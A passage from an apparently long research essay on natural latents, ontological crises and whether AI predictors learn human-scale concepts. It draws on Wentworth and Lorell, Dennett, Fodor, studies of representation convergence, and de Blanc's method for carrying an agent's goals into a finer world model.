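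An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some deterministic constraint, such as "the backs match", and are independent once you know its value. Many related observables satisfy no such constraint. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of toss and report can occur, so only a constant can be determined from each alone without error.

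*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, a post from January 2026, notes that any pair of observables has three candidate latents: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. For the coin toss and its report, the constant leaves 0.53 bits unexplained. A copy of the toss explains everything, but someone who sees only the report is still uncertain about the toss by 0.47 bits. No other function of the toss and the report has a smaller total error. Although the two are strongly related, there is no concept that both agents must share.

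This matters for the argument about values because people often apply concepts using clues that are individually unreliable. A doctor, for example, may judge how ill a patient is from a cough, a temperature chart and the patient's own account. Combining clues can help. Wentworth and Lorell note that for a die of unknown bias, single rolls give a poor error bound, but two batches of 500 rolls give a much better one. Batching works here because there are many rolls and each depends on the bias in the same way.

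### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but people build more detailed models largely to make better predictions. The agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, which partly resolves this conflict. A molecular model may add new observables, such as the readings of an instrument Alice does not know about, and the theorem allows any disagreement about those.

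Alice can also make her observables coarser until the disagreement nearly disappears. Newton's theory gets the orbit of Mercury wrong by 43 arcseconds per century, which precise measurements reveal. If the observables are Mercury's positions to the nearest degree over a few decades, Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost the same values.

The agents must also agree on how to divide up what they observe. In the two-card example, suppose Bob cuts each card down the middle and treats the two left halves as one observable and the two right halves as the other. Each half shows its card's rank and suit, so either observable reveals exactly which two cards were drawn. The natural latent for this division is the identity of both cards, about 12 bits instead of one. Bob's latent still includes the colour in this case, but in general the theorem gives no guarantee unless Bob's latents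 also mediate between the observables Alice chose.

### Tiny mixtures

Two agents can make almost the same predictions and still have natural latents that contain substantially different information. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows this for the case where the difference between the agents' probabilities is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the amount of evidence needed to move from one agent's view to the other's.

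The counterexample is a channel that takes a million random bits as input and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. For the agent who expects a copy, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the agent who expects noise, the input and output have essentially nothing in common, so an empty latent is natural, with a similar error. The divergence between the agents is therefore about 50 bits, while their latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages and smaller probabilities can make this mismatch exponentially large compared with the divergence.

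These agents expect completely different outputs, so they do not agree in any ordinary sense. The post acknowledges this and discusses using another measure of distance, but keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it fits the mathematics of information and thermodynamics. Some commenters question whether robustness is desirable. One suggests that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment should sometimes change how researchers divide up a whole subject. Another suggests that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for "copy" and "noise", along with a probability for each hypothesis, as people do with rival theories.

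The post partly fixes the problem by constructing a particular natural latent through resampling, which means drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given the others. The two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they usually reveal about the message. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the data. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, although the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

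The post also suggests basing the theory on a single distribution, such as the true one, which points to a condition weaker than full agreement. The proof that a mediator determines anything redundant uses only one probability distribution, so it can use Bob's alone. Alice's concept then has to be redundant under Bob's distribution, but Bob does not have to share her other predictions. This condition fails for the channel, because the agent who expects noise does not think the output reveals the input. It holds for air at equilibrium, because an agent who has replaced classical physics with quantum mechanics will still predict that the two samples have the same temperature.

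Translation can therefore survive quite large changes in a world model, provided the new model still implies that the old concept can be determined from each of the two observables. However, nobody can check this condition before the new model exists.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of a natural latent. In the deterministic definition, given above, either observable fixes the latent's value. The stochastic definition still requires mediation, but replaces redundancy with the weaker condition that each observable alone gives as much information about the latent as both together.

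A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of latent with a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin after looking at the mirror, and vice versa, temperature could be a stochastic natural latent, even though neither clue gives you its exact value. The corresponding deterministic latent would be something like "in the range where mirrors fog", which you could determine from either clue. Another commenter notes that this works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

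Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent with small errors exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. This would be useful because stochastic latents are easier to find in data. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and the conjecture would then guarantee a deterministic latent nearby.

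They announced a proof in August 2025. It relied on a lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), according to which replacing a latent with one sampled from X₂ alone makes its redundancy error at most nine times larger. The argument for the lemma first dilutes the latent, replacing it with a constant most of the time, so that all the errors become tiny. It then assumes that for tiny errors the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, which behaves like ordinary distance. The total distance is then at most the sum of three short distances.

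The second step of the proof does not follow, because dilution multiplies the divergence and the squared distance by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same however small both become. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw, and the conjecture was open again for about a year.

On 11 August 2026 David Lorell posted a new proof of the conjecture for two observables, with a constant of 1,771. He developed it with the help of AI systems and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. If a stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.01 bits, the proof guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of no more than about 18 bits, a bound that is useless for a concept containing only a few bits. Others soon brought the constant down to 96, and numerical experiments suggest the true value is around 2.

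None of this affects the translation theorem in *Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell state it for deterministic latents from the beginning, and its proof uses neither the conjecture nor the failed lemma. The conjecture does affect how easily researchers can find cases where the theorem applies.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but people use many concepts at once, each of which applies to only some of what they see. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with this more general case. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's.

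Suppose a dealer lays out four cards with the same back colour, chosen by a coin toss. Cards 1 and 2 share a randomly chosen suit, cards 3 and 4 share a suit chosen separately, and each card has its own random rank. The back colour is the only thing you can read off every card, but it doesn't explain why the suits match within each pair, so the four cards together have no natural latent. Condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. Here it would use one latent for the colour, one for each pair's suit and one for each card's rank.

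Eisenstat scores such a model by taking each set of observables, adding up the bits in all the latents that affect any of them, and comparing the total with the bits in the observables. For card 1, the latents are the colour (1 bit), the suit (2 bits) and the rank (3.7 bits), which add up to 6.7 bits, exactly the information in the card. A model that put everything into one big latent would score badly, because you would need all of it to describe a single card.

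If two agents both have models with perfect scores, their latents correspond, though not always one to one. Each latent must match only when combined with the latents that apply more widely. For example, one agent might have a latent for the suit of cards 1 and 2. The other might have a latent that means "hearts" when the backs are red and "spades" when they are blue. Neither suit latent determines the other, but the suit and back-colour latents together contain the same information in both models.

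Condensation therefore covers whole systems of concepts, with natural latents as a special case, but it requires a stronger assumption about Bob. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem only requires his latents to account for what the observables have in common, however much extra information they contain. Condensation also requires him to have organised his model efficiently.

### What the theorem guarantees

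Suppose Alice and Bob agree about two observables, and Bob's latents account for everything the observables have in common. Then any quantity that can be determined from each observable alone is a function of Bob's latents or, in this report's terms, recoverable from Bob's model.

The theorem doesn't show that Bob's model represents the quantity. He may never have computed it, like the brute-force agent that simulates every molecule. *Natural Latents* suggests reasons why agents with limited capacity would tend to use natural latents, but these are separate from the proof. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that a neural network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a human's, and claims only an approximate correspondence "in at least some cases".

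It also does not show that any particular human concept is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main examples are a gas, a die, a coin and a Markov chain, and they leave agents to find out which words refer to natural latents and over which parts of the world.

When a concept does qualify, Alice can at least compute the translation without understanding how Bob's latent works, provided she knows how to compute L from X₁. She takes the current value of Bob's latent, uses his model to generate a value of X₁ from it, and computes L from the result. Since Bob's latent determines L, every value of X₁ that his model generates this way will give the same answer.

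However, the method recovers only what can be inferred from the observables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the readings of two thermometers in the room. Alice may think of L as the temperature of the air, but by the definition of redundancy, L is a quantity she can read off either thermometer. If both are in lukewarm water, as in the earlier example, the translation from Bob's model will correctly give their shared reading. Bob's model may also contain the fact that the air is freezing, but the theorem gives Alice no way to find it.

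## Whether a better predictor needs human-scale concepts

The translation theorem shows what someone could recover from an agent's model, but the agent itself may not represent that information. The brute-force agent predicts without using the concept of temperature. A system might likewise predict people extremely well without using the concepts they use to describe themselves, such as belief, promise and pain. Philosophers argued about this possibility for decades before anyone could look for an answer inside a trained network.

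### The Martian physicists

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything really has beliefs if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

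The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead. They no more need to think about our beliefs than an engineer needs to think about a thermostat's. If so, beliefs might exist only from the point of view of creatures too limited to do the physics.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has overlooked a real pattern, even though all its predictions were correct.

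In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will follow a phone call. Mrs Gardner learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. It cannot explain how the human made the prediction with so little information.

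These examples are good evidence that the patterns exist, but weaker evidence that a predictor has to represent them. A Martian could rerun its simulation with different finger movements and find that the market hardly changes, so it could recover the pattern from its model. But it does not need those extra runs to predict what actually happens that afternoon.

Dennett also argues that the Martians must have some concept of belief, because they theorise, communicate and place bets, and so must think of themselves and each other as having beliefs. This argument applies to an AI system that negotiates with people, but less clearly to one that only makes forecasts. It covers belief and desire, but not pain or promises.

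### Descriptions shorter than the data

Ten years later Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a test for when a pattern is real. He considers a picture of five black squares in a row, made of 900 black or white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the squares takes far fewer, although any stray dots have to be listed as exceptions. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description.

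A pattern can pass the test even with a lot of noise. If 1% of the dots are flipped at random, an efficient list of the exceptions needs about 73 bits. At 10% it needs about 420, and at 25% about 730. Even at 25%, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than recording every dot, and most people would see the squares easily. At 50% the description is no shorter than the full record, so there is no pattern.

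People often don't care about the exceptions. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder on each bet. Jones may still get richer, because he can place more bets. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test.

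Real patterns can also conflict. Dennett describes two people who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about particular decisions, including important ones, and there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. This matters for the argument about values because a machine could find a real pattern in human behaviour that differs from the one people use.

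Recognizing a good pattern can greatly reduce the computation needed for a prediction. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer inside it. Dennett borrows an estimate that a machine of roughly this kind would occupy about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew what it was could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Predicting that a person will duck when someone throws a brick avoids about as much computation, because the predictor doesn't have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

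The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires with something better. Dennett accepts that this could happen, but doubts that a description close to the neural details would be worth the effort to use. His doubt depends on how much computation the description would require, and a machine may easily do calculations that are impractical for a person.

### Money and fluids

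Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives a different reason why higher-level concepts might last. The special sciences are those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good, applies to monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shells, dollar bills or signatures on cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated alternatives. To support a law, the list would also have to cover forms of money that nobody has invented.

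Fodor concludes that economics groups events in ways that physics has no reason to. Economists could treat each physical form of money as a separate kind, but would then lose the generalisations that make economics worth doing. On this view, special sciences exist because of how the world is organised, and we would still need them even if particles were large enough to see.

If Fodor is right, some human-scale concepts have laws of their own that no advance in physics will make redundant. That supports premise 1 of the argument about values but makes the thick reading of premise 2 harder to defend. An agent with a molecular model could not use the function from microstates to "a monetary exchange is taking place", because the function would exist only as an endless list.

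However, something with many physical forms can still have a short rule. A gas and the light in an oven have little in common physically, but 1/T = ∂S/∂E gives the temperature of both. Money might have a short rule too, such as "whatever people accept because they expect others to accept it". But applying that rule to a molecular model would first require rules for people and their expectations.

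Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks philosophers have overstated the separation between the sciences. Doctors use positron emission scanners, organic chemists rely on thermodynamics, and physicists have derived the equations of fluid flow from the behaviour of atoms, most completely for thin gases. Wallace thinks a large-scale object such as a fluid is a pattern, and that the pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, especially for explaining and predicting. He calls this Dennett's criterion. He denies that a fluid is simply the sum of its atoms, because the atoms are scattered through empty space while the fluid in the equations is continuous. He also denies that it is a convenient fiction. Wallace had already used patterns in *Everett and Structure* (2001) to explain how the everyday world could emerge from quantum theory.

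Calling a description useful raises the question of who it is useful to. According to Wallace, whether some of the fine-grained variables follow their own law is a matter of mathematics, and usefulness only affects how people choose to put that law into words. This is convincing for fluids. But a predictor with plenty of computing power and an interest in individual atoms might never use the law, even though it could. Wallace is hesitant about applying his account to minds. He points out that no system in physics has a fraction of the complexity of a bacterium, and that any reduction of cognition to physics exists today only in fragments.

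### Choosing the right cause

Concepts are useful for acting as well as for predicting, because an agent that acts also needs to know what would happen if it changed something. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet card. "Because it was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card.

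The philosopher of science James Woodward makes this idea precise with a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. Suppose the value of a macro-level variable is fixed, such as whether the card is red. If changing further details, such as the exact shade, then makes no difference to the effect, the macro-level variable is an appropriate cause to cite. The condition is closely related to closure, but it concerns a single effect and what happens under intervention. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there can read it, and changing the colour of the letters will matter much less than changing what they mean.

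The right cause to cite depends on the effect being explained. The exact shade of the card does not affect the pigeon's response, but a printer trying to match the ink needs to know it. Woodward's condition therefore supports using a macro-level concept for some purposes, but it does not show that the finer description contains any error.

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that a macro-level description of a system can contain more causal information than the micro-level description. They called this causal emergence and measured it using effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the average number of bits of information that the next state provides about the state the experimenter chose.

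Take a system with the same three microstates as before, but new probabilities:

| State now | Next state a₁ | Next state a₂ | Next state b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter chooses each microstate a third of the time, each is also the next state a third of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. After a₁ or a₂, one bit of that uncertainty remains, and after b, none does, so the average is 0.67 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.92 bits.

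We can now group a₁ and a₂ into macrostate A and let macrostate B contain only b. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, the effective information is exactly 1 bit, so the macro description scores higher.

The main objection is that the two calculations use different experiments. The micro-level calculation sets each microstate equally often, so the system is in A two-thirds of the time, whereas in the macro calculation it is in A half of the time. If the experimenter instead chooses a₁ and a₂ a quarter of the time each and b the other half, the micro-level calculation gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the same as the macro level. In general, grouping states can never increase the information that one variable carries about another if the frequencies of the underlying states stay the same.

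Hoel later compared a macro description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line, so he treats the change of frequencies as part of the explanation. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the uniform distribution comes from outside the system. They also pointed out that instructions such as "set the system to A" are ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless here because a₁ and a₂ behave identically, but it would matter in the earlier system, where a₁ left A with probability 0.1 and a₂ with probability 0.5.

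Hoel's revised theory, Causal Emergence 2.0 (2025), scores each level by how reliably causes determine their effects and how specific each effect is to its cause, and then calculates what each level adds. With equal frequencies, the score is effective information divided by the largest value possible for that number of states. The micro level in the example scores 0.92/1.58 = 0.58 and the macro level scores 1. If the macro calculation keeps the micro level's frequencies, two-thirds A and one-third B, the macro level still scores 0.92. Its advantage therefore no longer depends entirely on changing the frequencies, and most of it now comes from dividing by a smaller maximum.

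Both scores measure something an agent might want, namely a small set of options with dependable results. But a predictor that tracks a₁ and a₂ separately would predict exactly as well as one that combines them, using slightly more resources.

### Where minds differ from gases

We can describe a room's temperature without tracking its molecules because the molecular details average out long before the room cools. A mind has no comparable separation of time scales. Neurons fire within milliseconds, a sentence takes seconds, and a promise can last for decades. One overheard sentence may change what a person does for years, so the fast details don't reliably average out before the slow variables change.

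People also differ from one another in ways that molecules do not. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which complex behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system takes its structure from a complex environment. Gases are an example of the first kind, and brains, economies and language models are examples of the second. In a brain, learning adjusts each connection individually. Coarse variables can still make the details of such a system irrelevant, but the easy proofs of closure that work for gases do not apply because the parts are not interchangeable.

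Concepts like belief can still be useful. The notes *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) object to a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a way to tell, in any possible state of the world, whether a sentence about someone's beliefs is true. On this view, such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, much as temperature has meaning only near equilibrium.

A machine might still predict better with different approximations. Dennett repeats an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt about animals that eat insects. A bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater works over an area full of ants without needing to count them. A system with detailed records of someone's sleep, heart rate and messages might likewise do better with fifty overlapping states than with "angry", "tired" and "sad".

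The evidence on whether finer detail helps to predict people is mixed. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for teenagers, such as their school grades, from thousands of survey answers collected since birth. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. The team then used its predictions to find what one of the older models had missed. Their revised model used ordinary psychological terms and performed about as well as Centaur, so better prediction did not require giving up human concepts in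 that case.

### Predictors with and without limits

A predictor with unlimited computing power and perfect data would need no groupings. But computing power doesn't remove the limits on data, so any real predictor has to work with probabilities and whatever it can measure. The ε-machine of a webcam feed is the smallest model that predicts the feed as well as possible. It need not contain a separate state for "someone made a promise", even if the promise could be worked out from it.

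A predictor with limited computing power has to group states, and this is the best general reason to expect that a machine will represent some coarse concepts. It is a weaker reason to expect human concepts, because a machine has different limits from a person. Human concepts have to suit human senses and memory, and children have to be able to learn them from conversation.

The argument for overlap is better when the system has to predict people. Dennett observes that what people do sometimes depends almost entirely on whether they believe a certain thing. In these cases, human concepts are among the causes of what they do. A tenant heats the room because she thinks of what she said last year as a promise, and a court enforces a lease because the judge classifies it as a contract. Tracking how people classify things would therefore help a system predict their behavior with less computation.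 The system would then represent "what these people count as a promise", which is enough for prediction but may not be enough for judging what anyone ought to do.

### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. To compare two networks, the team gave them the same inputs and measured what share of each input's nearest neighbours the networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more neighbours in common with each other. The team also compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. Better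 language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 16%, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have supported a narrower claim. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, using only the shape of each code, although the models had all learned from human text. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the apparent agreement in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues reported the same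 year that agreement between vision and language models falls substantially when the comparison uses millions of examples instead of a thousand. With so many examples, an input's nearest neighbours are much more alike, so two models must agree about finer distinctions to pick the same ones. The remaining agreement seems to be about rough categories.

Rough agreement between a machine's concepts and human-scale ones may be very useful, since words such as "dog" and "person" are rough categories. It is not enough for borderline cases, such as whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, where people need to know the exact boundary of the machine's category.

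### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can predict accurately without learning the concepts that scientists would use. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had already learned to use Newton's law, this small amount should have been enough, but it predicted the forces badly. The team also searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions. They found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, each complicated and without physical meaning.

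The network had enough information to recover the force, because Newton's law gives it from the masses and positions, but it did not represent the force in a form that it could reuse. General relativity also predicts well without treating gravity as a force, but the changing formulas suggest that the network had no single law of its own to replace Newton's. The team found something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained on lists of moves tended to treat different positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves, which is efficient for predicting the next move but useless for counting the pieces.

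A follow-up in 2026 by Ziming Liu and colleagues suggests that the outcome depends on the network's design. They changed a transformer so that it handled positions smoothly and its errors did not build up. When it could use a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse to the path, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Both methods predict the orbit. Limits therefore do push a predictor towards particular concepts, but slightly different limits can lead to different ones.

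### Human categories and machine categories

In a 2025 study of how people and vision models categorise images, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 473 people and the models to pick the odd one out from sets of three images. When two images came from the same everyday category and the third did not, the models agreed with people in roughly 70 to 82% of cases. When the three images showed very different things, the models agreed with people in about 36 to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing and about 62% for people's agreement with each other. The models often relied on texture or background colour where people relied on broad distinctions such as living and non-living.

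The team then built a model that imitated millions of human judgments and used it to retrain the other models. The retrained models' agreement with people on the difficult sets rose to about 66–69%. They also got better at several other tasks, including recognising objects from only a few examples and in unfamiliar conditions.

The improvement supports the view that human categories capture something useful about the world, and that the models would have benefited from them from the start. This support is weaker than it looks, because people also chose and labelled the test images. The improvement also counts against the idea that training for accuracy alone is enough to produce human categories, since these models were already highly capable and still lacked the broadest ones.

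### Chess without human games

Most networks learn from photographs people took and text people wrote, so it's hard to tell whether they share human concepts because those concepts fit the world or because they fit the data. A critic of the convergence claims made this point in February 2026. Photographers choose what to photograph and how to frame it, and writers use the categories of their language. Networks trained on such material would share human concepts even if the world could be described well in many other ways. The critic expects networks trained on other data, such as protein folding or cosmology, to learn different concepts.

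AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, provides a partial test because it learned entirely by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They could identify many of these concepts from that activity with simple formulas, and could see when each one appeared during training. Because AlphaZero developed these concepts without learning from human games, they seem to be useful to anyone who plays chess well.

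AlphaZero also had other concepts. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished its preferred continuations from inferior ones. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that patterns from human games could not easily reproduce. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were so few players and positions, but the results suggest that a stronger player can have concepts that experts lack and can partly learn.

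Models of molecules and materials provide a test further from human culture. In 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them, whose inputs ranged from chemical formulas written as text to the positions of atoms in space. The better models represented familiar molecules in similar ways. On structures very different from their training data, however, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The researchers concluded that data and design still limit what these models learn.

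Shared human data therefore can't fully explain shared concepts. But the rules determine what matters in chess, and the laws of physics determine what matters in chemistry, so neither result shows that a system would arrive at "person", "pain" or "promise" without learning from people. A direct test would be to train a network to predict human behaviour from physical measurements alone, with no words or labels, and then look for those concepts in its internal representations.

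Until someone runs such a test, the safest explanation for the human concepts in current language models is that people wrote the text the models were trained on. That is still good news for anyone looking for those concepts in a network, but it means their presence depends on how developers train the network. A developer who trained mainly on other data, or rewarded a system mainly for results, would have less reason to expect them.

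## Carrying values into a finer model

An agent that uses a finer model needs a rule for valuing the model's states, even if the model lets someone compute every human-scale concept. In the room at 20 °C, the formula for temperature supplied that rule. De Blanc looks for a more general method for ontological crises in which nobody has such a formula.

### Translating states

Call the set of states in the old ontology O₀ and the set in the new one O₁. The agent's goal is a function U that gives each state in O₀ a score. De Blanc's remedy is to find a translation map φ from O₁ to O₀ and to translate each new state x before scoring it:

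U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

Mathematicians write this combined function as U∘φ. The map has to run from new to old because the agent now plans in the new ontology, while only the old states have scores. In the room example, φ turns a list of molecules into a temperature. When the correspondence is uncertain, φ can give a probability for each old state, and the new score is the average of the old scores weighted by those probabilities.

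De Blanc works out φ for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model changes state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the resulting state. The method looks for φ and a second map, from old states back to new ones, that let each model stand in for the other. It tests the maps by translating a state of the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translating the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and both models should predict the same signals. A computer program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. This extends the "evolve, then group" test for closure to models that do not match exactly.

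### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and settled on different answers in different runs. The table shows the best map from ten runs and how it carries two possible goals into the new model.

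| New cell | Old cell according to φ | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc gave the agent the goal of standing at the right end. That goal carries over exactly, partly because the agent can see when it has reached that end, whichever model it uses.

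When the goal is at old cell 2, by contrast, the map gives new cell 2 the full score and new cell 3 about half, although nobody decided that new cell 3 was worth half as much. An agent in new cell 3 knows exactly where it is, yet it gets the same score as it would for a 50/50 chance of being in old cell 2 or old cell 3. That score affects what the agent does. Suppose it is in new cell 3 with one move left and the floor is slippery, so that a step to the left reaches cell 2 with probability p and otherwise lands the agent in cell 4. It will take the step if p is above 0.503 and stay put if p is below.

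The builders might have picked cell 2 of the old corridor because it was one step from the left end, two steps from the right end, or a third of the way along. In the new corridor, cell 2 is one step from the left end, cell 3 is two steps from the right end, and the point a third of the way along lies between them. The old score fits all three descriptions equally well, so the agent cannot use it to choose among them.

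The map's predictions are also worst in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4, but if the agent makes the prediction through the old model and translates back, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and cell 5 about 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it. That is true of the end cells, but new cell 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and more often as cell 2 or cell 4. An agent could treat such mismatches as a sign that the old ontology has no good counterpart for a state, and ask its builders about that state instead of accepting the average.

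A reader of de Blanc's paper objected in 2013 that U∘φ can be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. Suppose an agent believes in ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its score is the number of its position. It then learns that each position consists of ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 in all. Under U∘φ, every position from 30 to 39 scores 3, and the score jumps to 4 at position 40. If the aim was to get as far along the line as possible, a smooth score such as (x − 4.5)/10 for position x seems better. It has the same average as U∘φ over each block of ten, but so do infinitely many other functions. The reader proposed choosing among them by preferences about preferences, for example that scores should be smooth, symmetrical or simple, and pointed out that the agent's builders would have to supply these.

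Someone else replied that φ gives probabilities, so it can blend neighbouring states and smooth out the jumps. The score of 0.503 for new cell 3 is such a blend. Blending makes sense if being near the goal is nearly as good as being there, but not if the agent needs to be in cell 2 to press a button, because being close then has no value.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's actions and signals stay the same, and it leaves continuous models and steps of different lengths to future work. Natural latents provide a more general guarantee that a map exists for some concepts, but either kind of map can only carry over scores that the old goal already assigned. The search for φ also doesn't use U, so it would find the same map for an agent that cared about cell 2 and for one that cared about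 the right end.

### Why carry the value over at all?

Using U∘φ is one consistent way to resolve an ontological crisis. The agent could also give every state in the new model the same score and stop caring about temperature, which would be consistent too. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this second response in the Arbital entry on rescuing the utility function.

He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Then scientists show that heat consists of the disordered motion of particles. Some of these people despair because they conclude that the universe contains no heat, only particles that make our nerves fire as if there were. Others reply that this motion is heat, that a warm bath has plenty of it, and that they will go on valuing it.

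The two groups agree about the physics. When the first group says "there is really no such thing as heat", it relies on the further rule that only the basic constituents of the universe can have value. Physics contains neither that rule nor Yudkowsky's default, which is that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X unless they have another reason not to. This is why he presents the default as a normative principle. People who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter will still do so if they follow the default.

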